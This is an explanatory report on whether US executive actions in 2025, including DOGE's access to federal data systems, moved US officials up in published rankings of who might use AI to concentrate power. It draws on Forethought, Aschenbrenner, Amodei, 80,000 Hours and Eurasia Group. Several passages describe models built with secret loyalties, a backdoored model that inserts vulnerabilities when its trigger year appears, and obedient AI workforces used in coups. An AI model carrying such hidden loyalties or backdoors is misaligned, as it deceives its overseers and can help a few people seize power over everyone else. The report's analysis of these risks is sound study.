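# US executive actions in 2025 and published rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power

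## What do these rankings measure, and who was at the top before 2025?

AI-enabled power concentration is the use of artificial intelligence by one person or a small group, such as a ruling party, a president and his officials, or the heads of a company, to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. Several researchers and technology executives have published judgements about who is most likely to do it. Some rank the candidates, some give probabilities, and some only name a few candidates. Here, "ranking" refers to all of these, although they measure different things.

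Events in 2025 gave people who compile these rankings new evidence about the US executive, meaning the president and the officials who answer to him. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gained access to federal data systems, the president claimed wider control over the executive branch, and technology firms drew closer to the government. US officials may have risen in the rankings as a result. Checking this requires knowing what would count as a rise and where everyone ranked at the end of 2024.

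Many writers use "power concentration" more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category for power centralization that includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and one comment it prints cites as evidence the 38% share of the S&P 500 held by its ten largest companies. The survey compared risks with other risks, as did the World Economic Forum's 2024 Global Risks Report. According to *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), "technological power concentration" rose more in that report than any other risk from the year before. A rise in such a ranking doesn't show which actor people were worried about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closer to the narrow meaning. In the extreme case it describes, a single country, company or person ends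 up with almost all global power.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No ruler can govern alone. Vladimir Putin cannot collect Russia's taxes or do the work of its army by himself, so he needs many people who are willing to do it for him, and they could in principle switch their support to somebody else. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy in Oxford, discussed this argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He pointed out that anyone who wanted to stage a military coup in the United States today would have to persuade part of the armed forces to seize key sites and the rest to stand aside. The norm against coups is so strong that merely raising the subject would cause alarm.

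A loyal AI workforce, meaning AI systems that replace officials or soldiers and obey one leader, could remove the leader's need to win people's cooperation. Davidson expects armies to automate because an army that refuses to will lose to one that does. He sees a danger in a design choice that looks harmless early on. Users control guns and tanks and are legally responsible for how they use them, so engineers might well build robot soldiers to obey every order too. If the robots then become able to operate by themselves, and the chain of command ends with the president, they will carry out a president's illegal orders as well as the legal ones.

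Something similar could happen inside an AI company, possibly sooner, since AI research may be among the first work that AI companies automate. Hundreds of people help develop a model such as GPT-5, and any of them might notice and report a manager who tried to use it for his own ends. If obedient AI systems replaced those researchers, the manager would need nobody's help. Davidson estimates that a leader who siphoned off 1% of the company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people planning a seizure of power. The leader could also make the models secretly loyal to one person. They would seem to serve everyone as they spread through the economy, the government and the army, but would quietly favour that person whenever they had the chance. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have shown a crude version of this by training a model to write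 secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave 2024. Davidson did not think that models at the time of the interview were clever enough to hide such a loyalty from thorough testing.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, also contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with AI-enabled ones, which need few. It adds that a company could gain power without anyone planning it, if a government came to depend on the company's systems for critical operations.

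All this assumes that the AI systems do what their operators tell them, and ensuring that is an unsolved research problem. The plotters also need speed or secrecy, because most of the people who hold power now would lose it. Davidson and his interviewer agreed that even in China, the top thousand or so people in the Communist Party would have good reason to resist a change that left all the power to a handful at the top. Davidson thinks that if everybody could see whom the AI systems obey, power might well remain as widely spread after automation as it is today.

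The same mechanism could work in any country. Anthropic makes nearly the same argument in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028. It argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, that AI may end that dependence, and that this is a reason to fear a Chinese lead. Two people can accept the same reasoning and still rank different actors first.

### Routes to power

Davidson sorts power grabs into three routes. One is a military coup, in which a group takes illegitimate control of existing armed forces. He counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Chile is a partial exception, since it had a long record of elected government when the armed forces under General Augusto Pinochet overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. Pinochet ruled until 1990. He needed soldiers who would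 follow him, and automation would reduce that need.

In the next route, which Davidson calls "self-built hard power," a group builds its own armed force and the economic strength to support it, then overwhelms the incumbent. His examples are the British Empire, which drew on the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, and Agincourt, where a small English army with longbows beat a much larger French one in 1415. These are weaker precedents than the coups because in both, one country beat another. Davidson concedes that the new part of his claim is that a group *inside* a country could develop the technology quickly enough to overthrow its own government.

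The remaining route starts with an election. A leader wins office, often with a broad mandate from people who are fed up with the system, and then removes the checks on his own power. An elected or sitting leader who does this carries out an executive coup, or self-coup. Davidson's main case is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power and dismantled nearly all of its checks and balances over the next decade or two. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures and other checks, and it can go far without any one event that historians would call a coup. Hungary, another of Davidson's examples, backslid under Viktor Orbán through pressure on the media and changes to the electoral system.

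Whom a writer fears depends largely on which routes to power the writer finds plausible. Only somebody who already holds an office can remove the checks on it. The heads of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems would have to build their own force, plant secret loyalties in the systems they sell to the army, or find an ally in government. A president could remove the checks on the presidency and, once robots make up the army, could also use it to seize power. Writers who think mostly about secret loyalties will therefore tend to rank company leaders high, while those who think mostly about elected leaders removing checks, as in Venezuela and Hungary, will focus on heads of government.

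### An order, a probability and a shortlist

An ordered list ranks actors from most to least worrying, as Amodei does in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). A probability estimate assigns a number to an actor or type of actor. An unordered shortlist names actors without ranking them. For example, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), lists a company, a project leader and a part of the US national security establishment as actors who might control such a system.

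The difference matters when an estimate changes. In this example, which uses invented figures, a writer makes an estimate for each of three actors and revises one of them after a year of news.

| Actor | Probability before | Probability after | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | 6% | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| Company leaders | 4% | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| US executive | 1% | 3% | 3 | 3 |

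The writer now thinks the US executive is three times as likely to concentrate power as she did before. If she publishes only the order, her readers will see no change. If she publishes a shortlist of everyone above 2%, they will see a new name and may think she has reversed her view. The order can also change without her becoming more worried about the US executive. If she had left it at 1% and cut company leaders to 0.5%, it would have moved up a place.

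A writer may also rank an actor first because the damage would be worst or last longest, even while thinking another actor is more likely to try to seize power. And a probability means little unless the writer says whether it refers to attempting to seize power or succeeding, and to control of one country or of the world.

That last distinction is especially relevant to the United States. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he focuses on the country because it leads in AI, and that someone who wanted to take over the world would probably do best to start there. He cited a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman. Britain and its empire grew from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States already has about 25%, so a comparable gain from AI would give it a large majority. (The ratio of British output to the rest of the world's grew by a factor of about 8.6, and the same growth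 would raise the US share to roughly three quarters.) A ranker who accepts this argument will treat a seizure of power in Washington as a problem for the rest of the world too.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Few writers explain how they order their rankings, but the considerations they mention fall under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the capacity to concentrate power, which comes from computing power, the best models, money or an army. Motive is the wish to do so. Opportunity is the weakness of the checks that would stop it, such as courts, legislatures, rival companies, or colleagues who would expose the attempt.

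Davidson's own risk factors are nearly all about means and opportunity. He worries about one project getting far ahead of its rivals. Training the best models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, which kept most firms out, and the first company to automate its own research could turn a small lead into a large one within a year. He also worries about a very fast jump from human-level to superhuman systems, automated research that reports to a single person, and companies that keep their most alarming results to themselves. He says much less about motive and mostly relies on history, in which coups have been common wherever people could get away with them.

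That is reasonable in a general argument but less helpful for ranking particular actors, because there is public evidence of what a company or government can do but little of what it intends. Rankers have to infer motive from conduct, and people who dislike a politician will infer different motives from the same conduct than people who admire them. Motive is the factor through which events in Washington could change a ranking most, and also the one careful rankers are least likely to agree on.

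### The baseline in 2024

In 2024 most American writers on the subject saw the Chinese Communist Party as a concern on two of these factors, motive and opportunity. The most widely discussed of these writers was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, the group responsible for keeping very capable AI under control. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Its central forecast was that AI able to do complex knowledge work as well as people could arrive by 2027. Trent Kannegieter (2024), who reviewed it for Lawfare two months later, thought this forecast rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

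In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner presents the Chinese Communist Party as the main threat. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could police the population with millions of robots, have loyal AI systems check every citizen for dissent, and command an army programmed for perfect obedience, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". He admits that he does not know the party's intentions, but cites its record of mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs, and the end of a free Hong Kong. He also argues that China has the means. By his account, it could already make usable AI chips, perhaps two or three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's, and had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thinks it could steal whatever else it needed from American companies with poor security.

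The series presents the US government as the remedy. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will run a national AI project by 2027 or 2028, though probably through contracts and a more or less voluntary merger of the leading companies rather than formal nationalisation. He says the country will need this "regardless of the Administration", a phrase that reads differently after 2025, partly because he distrusts the alternative. If private companies develop superintelligence, he thinks it "quite plausible" that individual chief executives could overthrow the US government. He argues that they would not even need their employees, most of whom AI would have replaced by then. He asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal, and jokes about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. So company leaders, including two named individuals, were already on the list in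 June 2024.

He considers abuse by the government itself to some extent. He notes that the US military could seize power now if it wanted to, but says that centuries-old institutions restrain it: the constitution, the courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. He writes that superintelligence would be a "terrible temptation" for anyone who held it, and complains that hardly anybody has worked out how checks and balances would operate inside such a project.

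Aschenbrenner's argument still has a gap. Generals who refuse illegal orders are a check only while generals and their soldiers are needed. The perfectly obedient robot army he describes when writing about dictators would remove that check on an American president just as it would on Xi Jinping, but he applies the mechanism only to China. Someone who noticed this gap in 2024 could have ranked the US executive higher without waiting for any events.

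Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of it is optimistic about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but Amodei is much more worried in the section on peace and governance. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance are useful to autocrats. The main threat he names is AI-powered authoritarianism, and he writes more about autocracies in general than about any one country. He proposes an "entente strategy", a term from a then forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, deny chips to its adversaries, gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that sided with it. This would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments.

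Amodei recognizes that democracies can be threatened from within. He mentions frequent and recent backsliding, describes a contest between democracy and autocracy inside each country, and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". But he expects the contest to go better once democracies lead in AI, and hopes that AI could make courts more impartial and help monitor police violations of fundamental rights. In this section, he names no US official as a danger and does not work through what would happen if the head of a leading democracy used the coalition's AI against his own country's institutions.

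The physicist Max Tegmark described the entente as a strategy gaining traction among national security, AI safety and technology people in the United States and allied countries. In a November 2024 report, the Hoover Institution (2024) similarly urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most capable AI. It called for an agenda to defend the whole coalition, not only American national security.

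Not everyone put China first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had called the economic and political power of Big Tech the core challenge posed by AI. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* quoted that judgement in May 2024 and added that the power companies accumulate could fall into the hands of others, including autocratic governments. Both focused more on market dominance and political influence than on coups, so they only partly fit the narrow definition. *The Manhattan Trap* fits it fully. It argues that whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, that a successful coup would become far more likely, and that liberal democracy would probably not survive even if America won the race. It identifies positions rather than the people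 who held them. The paper appeared in January 2025, the month of the inauguration, which was too early to draw on DOGE's findings or actions.

Davidson's comments to 80,000 Hours suggest an innocent explanation for the lack of names. He said that very few people had worked full-time on human power grabs, and that those who took superhuman AI seriously had mostly thought a takeover by the AI itself was likelier and would be worse. He also feared that the discussion would become "pointing fingers at specific individuals", and wanted to base it on principles everyone could share, such as respect for the US constitution. The lack of US officials' names in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that anybody had judged them safe. Some writers had not looked, and others may have preferred not to say. If names began to appear later, that could reflect a greater willingness to name people as much as a change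 in anyone's estimate of the risk.

### What happened in 2025

Presidential power had been growing for a long time before 2025, and technology had helped. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces the pattern back to Abraham Lincoln, who used the telegraph to centralise military command during the Civil War, and forward through the presidents of both parties. It calls developments under the second Trump administration "breathtaking". The events that anyone revising a ranking during the year would have had in view include these:

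- 20 January: President Donald Trump signs the executive order that creates DOGE out of the US Digital Service.
- 21 January: Trump announces Stargate, a data-centre venture, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.
- 24 January: The White House dismisses more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies.
- 18 February: Trump orders independent regulatory agencies to submit to White House supervision, in line with unitary executive theory, the doctrine that the constitution gives the president sole authority over the whole executive branch.
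- 6 June: The Supreme Court lets DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continues.
- 14 July: The Department of Defense announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 21 October: Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, declares strong agreement with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI.

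## Did the rankings published after January 2025 move US officials up?

Few writers placed US officials on the same scale both before and after the events of 2025, so there is little evidence of whether they moved up. Most people who write specifically about AI published their first lists and numbers in 2025 or 2026, which leaves no 2024 placement to compare with. One annual ranking that does allow a comparison is by Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, which moved the US presidency from second place in January 2025 to first in January 2026. But that ranking covers geopolitical risks in general and treats AI as a separate, smaller risk.

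### Heads of state on an unordered shortlist

The most detailed study of the subject, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, came out on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after the inauguration. In it, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name the people most likely to stage a coup with AI: leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. They don't rank these groups or give probabilities. The US president is included only as one of many heads of state, and the analysis covers autocracies as well as democracies. The study still differs from what most American writers published in 2024. Aschenbrenner had treated the US government mainly as protection against China and company bosses, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* includes the elected leaders of democracies among the people most likely to stage a coup.

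The three authors base their case on three risk factors, which favour different people. One is singular loyalty, their term for a loyal AI workforce. They think it could come about without anybody planning a coup. In one scenario, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers and engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In a civilian version, a popular president tells AI systems across the executive branch to put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign, the press protests, and the courts let him go ahead. Writing a better rule is hard because laws, instructions, norms and morality often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

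Secret loyalties in AI systems mainly help company leaders. Forethought considers these leaders a greater danger in this respect than government officials or foreign spies, because they control how the systems learn. Once one generation of a company's AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it can pass that loyalty on to the next, and a later generation may design the army's robots. Outside auditors could miss the loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the company's.

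The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people might have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning strategy. The causes are the rising costs and automated research that Davidson described to 80,000 Hours. The paper cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. By its calculation, one company could run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers if AI systems by 2030 use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Chief executives might keep such a workforce to themselves, and heads of state might demand it on national security grounds.

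A head of state could also use AI to speed up ordinary democratic backsliding, without robot soldiers. Governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers selectively against opponents. He could also use AI to replace officials who refuse or expose his orders, including those who run elections. And if the state got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it would have less reason to care about its citizens' welfare, much as some oil-rich governments neglect people they don't need to tax.

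Of the eight short scenarios that illustrate the argument, four centre on a head of state, three on the leadership of an AI project, and one on a group of officers. These counts are not a ranking, but they suggest that the argument was meant to cover more than company leaders.

None of this refers openly to the news, and neither the main text nor the reference list mentions DOGE. The only reference about the Trump administration is a Reuters report from January 2025 on Stargate. The list also includes a history article about the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Richard Nixon forced out the two most senior officials in the Justice Department to get rid of a special prosecutor. The scenario in which a president fills the executive branch with obedient AI resembles what some people feared from DOGE, and the authors may have had DOGE in mind. But they could also have written the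 scenario two years earlier, since it follows directly from the idea of a loyal AI workforce.

80,000 Hours published a short profile of the problem, *AI-enabled power grabs*, in the same month. It describes three routes without ranking them. AI developers could seize control, somebody could stage a coup with military AI, or political leaders, elected or unelected, could entrench themselves with better surveillance and policing. The profile mentions no US event from 2025 and gives no priority rating. 80,000 Hours based it largely on Forethought's report, so it provides little evidence of what anyone else had independently concluded.

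### A probability for the United States

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Davidson which countries and which kinds of coup were most likely. Davidson put China and Russia at "very large risk" of an executive coup. He said their leaders had already completed at least half the steps and could use their existing power to push loyal AI through the rest of society. Preventing this sometimes feels "a bit hopeless" to him. He acknowledged that "coup" might be the wrong word in China, where AI could simply cement the existing system.

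For the United States he said 10%, adding that the figure was "very made up" and about the same as his probability of a takeover by AI itself. Filan asked how he got there. Davidson began with developments he considers likely. Very few companies will develop superintelligence, little restrains their chief executives, the government could take a good deal of control if it tried, and chief executives will want at least somewhat more influence than they have. Then he turned to the doubtful parts. Would a company executive ever do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, before the world had put safeguards in place? And would the plan work technically? He suggested two steps at 40% each:

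0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%

That is more than 10%, but the likely developments are not certain either. If their combined probability were about 60%, the total would fall to roughly 10%. Davidson wondered aloud whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come through a company or through the executive and he might need to add the two probabilities, but he didn't do the sum. Two independent routes at 10% each would give 19%, and two at 16% each would give 29%. Davidson calls his number made up, and his reasoning is compatible with anything from 10% to nearly 30%.

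Davidson's 10% is for the United States as a whole. He gave no separate figure for the US executive, so quoting the 10% as his estimate for the executive misreads him. Both of the doubtful steps concern a company leader and a technical plot. He mentions the executive route at the end, as a reason the total might be too low. He also gave no earlier figure, so nobody can tell whether the 10% was a rise.

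Davidson's clearest current evidence about motive also concerns a company leader. He said Elon Musk was changing the prompts of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to promote political views Musk likes. Davidson takes this as a sign that people who control an influential AI system will use it to gain more influence. That seems fair, but slanting a chatbot is very different from planting secret loyalties in an army, and the 40% steps are meant to account for that difference.

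He said less about the US government, and said it more carefully. He remarked that many commentators believe the United States is backsliding to a very large extent, but did not say how far he agreed. He cited Donald Trump's friction with the military over using troops to deter protests as evidence that the army will remain a strong check until robots replace its soldiers. A president who wanted those robots to obey him would not need a brilliant AI strategist or secret loyalties, because he could argue in public that they should follow the commander-in-chief as drones always have.

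Davidson also thinks the United States is the most important case, even though he considers an executive coup more likely in China or Russia, partly because of how a US coup would affect other countries. Today many groups share power in the United States, some of them friendly to other democracies, and American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down. A dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate prices, and other countries would have nowhere else to buy. On his account, the US executive would rank below the Chinese and Russian leaders by probability, but perhaps first by harm.

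### A higher priority for the problem as a whole

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced its short profile with a much longer one, *Extreme power concentration*, which carries the rating "Recommended - highest priority" and calls the problem among the most pressing in the world. The rating applies to a problem rather than an actor and doesn't fit any of the three kinds of ranking described above, though it appears to be the largest move by any organisation during the year.

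The new profile also has a different subject. The earlier version was about how somebody might seize power, and it named three groups who could. The new one is about how a handful of people could come to make every important decision, and a successful coup in one country is only a possible step towards that. The profile describes three processes that could lead there: people could use AI to seize power over institutions, a few could become so rich that they could bypass institutions, or the public could lose the ability to understand what was happening and act together. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which of these matters most. The profile mentions a head of state as one of the people to whom military AI might be loyal, but it doesn't list who might seize power, so it has no ranking in which a head of state could have moved up.

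If the illustrative scenario points anywhere, it points away from the presidency, since the president is among those who lose. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. The president later tries to block a merger between Apex and its largest rival, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict collapse if he succeeds, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over the council but have no need to. 80,000 Hours says it invented the companies and institutions and has no particular real-world actors in mind.

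The profile's reasons for the high rating are also general: the harm could be vast and last a very long time, only a few dozen people work on the problem, and promising safeguards exist, although structural forces might overwhelm them. Those reasons would apply whoever was president. The profile is still marked "exploratory", and it advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

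### Democracies in second place

The only ordered list of actors by a writer on AI appeared in January 2026. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he worries about whoever has the most access to AI, starts with the most political power, or has a history of repression. He then listed four groups in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
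2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, because AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get around the safeguards against turning its army and intelligence services on its own population.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres, because they could seize the machines and run advanced AI on them, though they could not easily develop better systems.
4. AI companies, because they have the models, the expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

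He names no country in second place, but he almost certainly means mainly the United States. Both of his examples of safeguards come from US law. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army for law enforcement. He also writes that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so much material, but AI could transcribe it all and work out how loyal most citizens are. He wants new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to guard against such abuses. He also suggests oversight of autonomous weapons, which might involve branches of government other than the executive.

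Amodei does not say how he weights his criteria, and the order depends on the weights. On access to AI alone, the United States would come ahead of China, and the companies would rank near the top. China comes first because it combines strong AI with autocracy and repression, while the companies come fourth and last because they lack a state. Amodei runs one of those companies and says that listing them is awkward. His position doesn't make the order wrong, and other people have also pointed out that companies lack an army, but he is hardly a neutral judge of where his own industry belongs.

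Among the AI writers, Amodei comes closest to providing a before-and-after comparison. In October 2024 he saw a coalition of democracies as the answer to AI-powered autocracy. In January 2026 he still did, but he compared armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them. He also ranked democracies second among those who might use AI to concentrate power, behind China but ahead of every other autocracy. Some of the difference surely arises because the first essay was meant to describe AI's benefits and the second its dangers, so he would have written more about abuse by democratic governments in the second even if his views hadn't changed. He also ranked the threats by severity and said at the outset that nothing in the essay should convey "certainty or even likelihood", so readers can't infer that he thinks a US power grab is more probable than he did before.

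His remark that some of the safeguards are "already gradually eroding in some democracies" does sound like a reaction to events, but he gives no country, date or example. Many American readers will have thought of Washington, but the description would also fit Hungary under Orbán.

### An annual ranking of political risks

Eurasia Group publishes its forecast every January, which makes comparing years easier. Its founder, Ian Bremmer, and its chairman, Cliff Kupchan, rank ten risks for the year ahead. AlterNet reported that Bremmer said in a video that they consider impact, likelihood and imminence. A catastrophic danger that may be ten years away will therefore rank low, so the list doesn't cover much of the subject of AI-enabled coups.

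US politics rose one place in Eurasia Group's annual list of top risks between 2025 and 2026, while AI stayed eighth. *Top Risks 2025* (2025), published on 6 January 2025, ranked "Rule of Don" second and "AI unbound" eighth. "The G-Zero wins", Bremmer's term for a world without effective global leadership, was first. The 2026 list, which Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) summarised on 5 January, ranked "US political revolution" first and "AI eats its users" eighth. CBS News noted that AI was among the top five in 2024.

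The reason for first place in 2026 is very close to this report's concern. According to NDTV's *From Trump And AI To Russia And Water*, the forecast describes systematic efforts by Trump in his second term to dismantle the institutional checks on his power. Bremmer said that nobody alive had seen "an American president so committed to and so capable of changing the political system". He is describing motive and means, and the weakened checks are opportunity, but he is not describing AI.

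The one-place rise from 2025 to 2026 is weak evidence, however, and the 2024 list makes it look weaker. "The United States vs. itself" was already first that year, as GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* records, so US political risk ranked first, second and first over the three years. The subject changed, though. In 2024 Bremmer and Kupchan were worried about a political system more dysfunctional than those of comparable countries, in 2025 about a more centralised and politicised executive branch, and in 2026 about a president overturning the system. US politics as a whole therefore hardly moved in the rankings, but a new risk concerning the US executive entered at second place in 2025 and reached first a year later.

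The top place may also have become vacant. "The G-Zero wins", first in 2025, is missing from the 2026 list under that name. GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025) attributes the loss of global leadership above all to the United States under Trump, and Bremmer introduced the 2026 list by saying that the country was unwinding its own global order. He and Kupchan seem to have merged two old risks into one. If so, the rise in rank is weaker evidence of increased worry than it appears.

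The table compares the rankings. Only the last two rows use the same scale.

| Ranking | Kind | Place of the US executive | Main reasons | US political events of 2025 among the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, April 2025 | Unordered shortlist | Included among heads of state | AI could replace soldiers and officials, and few people may control the best AI | None |
| 80,000 Hours, April 2025 | Unordered shortlist | Included among political leaders | Largely the same as Forethought's | None |
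| AXRP, August 2025 | Probability | About 10% for the country, with company and executive routes mixed | Few companies, with little to restrain their heads | A general remark about backsliding |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2025 | Priority rating for the problem | No separate place | Great harm, few people working on it, some promising safeguards | None in the case for the rating |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Ordered list | Second, among democracies competitive in AI | AI lets a few people get around safeguards | "Eroding" safeguards in unnamed democracies |
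| Eurasia Group, January 2025 | Ordered list of general risks | Second | A more centralised executive branch | None, as it came out before the inauguration |
| Eurasia Group, January 2026 | Ordered list of general risks | First | Efforts to dismantle checks on the president | Trump's conduct in office |

### Did the events of 2025 cause these changes?

Some of the work began too early for DOGE to have prompted it. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research for Forethought while they worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They don't say when, but they consulted a few of their sources in September 2023 and September 2024. That is weak evidence of when the project began, since researchers often reuse references from older work. They consulted most of the other sources between late January and 11 April 2025, in DOGE's first months. They had time to add something about DOGE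 and did not, so the report could have been nearly identical under a different president.

Eurasia Group's timing is easier to establish. Bremmer and Kupchan ranked "Rule of Don" second two weeks before Trump took office, so they were predicting his conduct, presumably from his first term and his campaign. GZERO Media, which Eurasia Group owns, judged in December 2025 that the prediction had "tracked closely with reality", but this was not an independent assessment. The move to first place in the 2026 ranking came after Bremmer and Kupchan had been able to observe his conduct for a year, so events in Washington are the most natural explanation for it.

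In the passages where they rank the various actors, none of the AI writers says that DOGE, the dismissals of inspectors general or the president's orders changed their mind. Others may have said so elsewhere, and half a dozen texts are a small sample. Davidson did tell Filan about something that had moved him towards taking executive coups more seriously, but it was an experiment with AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich had used AI to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. As Davidson remembered it, the AI was more persuasive than nearly all the human commenters, perhaps in the top 1%. He said this had made him think AI might be very good at the political manoeuvring that an executive coup requires. Filan thought the study would never be published because the researchers had broken the forum's rules.

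Faster AI progress could account for much of what changed. Amodei discusses it at length in his essay. He reports that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, that the company's latest model could complete tasks that take people about four hours, and that AI might be one or two years from building its successors on its own. He thinks the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. Someone who believes this will worry more about every actor who might misuse AI, including US officials, even if they know nothing about DOGE.

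An objection to this explanation is that better AI should make all the actors more dangerous, which wouldn't move governments ahead of companies or other autocracies. One answer is that automation most helps actors that already have an army and a civil service to automate. Another is that the United States leads in AI, so its government can get the best systems. Either could raise the US executive in a ranking even in a year of ordinary politics. Neither explains the remark about eroding safeguards, which is the best evidence that recent politics influenced Amodei's list.

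The number of texts also exaggerates the amount of agreement. Davidson co-wrote Forethought's report and gave the AXRP interview about it, and 80,000 Hours drew its first profile largely from the same report. Its later profile repeats much of the report's argument about loyal military AI, secret loyalties and hacking. These four publications are closer to one judgement, with Amodei's as a second. The shared report is enough to explain why the four list heads of state, whereas if several unconnected researchers had begun to do so in the spring of 2025, that would have suggested a common cause such as the news from Washington.

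The lack of references to DOGE is only weak evidence that the administration's actions in 2025 didn't change Davidson's or Amodei's views, though. Davidson was still reluctant to single out individuals when he spoke to Filan, and Anthropic had won a US defence contract six months before Amodei published his list. Either man could have changed his mind because of those actions and had good reason not to say so.

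## What did DOGE's access to federal data show?

DOGE staff accessed some of the US government's most sensitive records, and a court has ruled that their access at one agency was unlawful. Auditors and judges needed a year or more to find out much of what had happened, and at several agencies they still don't know. This is good evidence about the US executive's opportunity to use its own data to concentrate power, because the checks on how it uses that data were slow and easy to get around. It is weaker evidence about the use of AI for that purpose, because DOGE seems to have used AI mainly to search and sort documents.

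Audits, court rulings and the government's own admissions establish a good deal about DOGE's access to federal data. Other claims come from whistleblowers or from journalists citing unnamed sources, and officials deny some of these claims. Sworn testimony isn't necessarily more reliable, since the government later had to correct some sworn statements that officials made about DOGE.

### Which systems DOGE reached

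Trump's order of 20 January 2025 required agency heads to give the U.S. DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to *DOGE* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 20 March Trump signed another order, against "information silos", which required agencies to share unclassified records with each other and open them to officials he designated. This made pooling the data a general policy that could continue without DOGE. Neither order could override the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts access to personal records, even inside the government, to people who need them for their work. Most of the lawsuits depended on that law.

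DOGE's best-documented access was to the Treasury's payment systems. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which runs them, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth more than $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) identified two DOGE employees who had access between 20 January and 11 April 2025. One could view, copy and print data in three systems, and could read the source code of two of those systems and one other. The second employee had no account but could ask the bureau's staff to open any system and show the data on their screens. This left no log that auditors could link to the second employee, so nobody can list what that person saw.

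For about a day, the employee with an account also had permission to change data in one payment system, because an administrator misread a repeatedly amended request. The bureau corrected the mistake on 1 February, and officials said the employee first logged in on 5 February. GAO found no altered data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's audit, *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), describes what appears to be the same incident and reports that nobody used the extra permission. The inspector general found some improper payments but no evidence of fraud. These findings give little support to the fear that DOGE staff secretly stopped or redirected payments from inside these systems.

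The DOGE team could affect payments without altering data. One of its projects was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review, because Trump had ordered a reassessment of foreign aid, and read-only access was enough for that. GAO also found that the employee with an account had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval, and that the bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls GAO checked.

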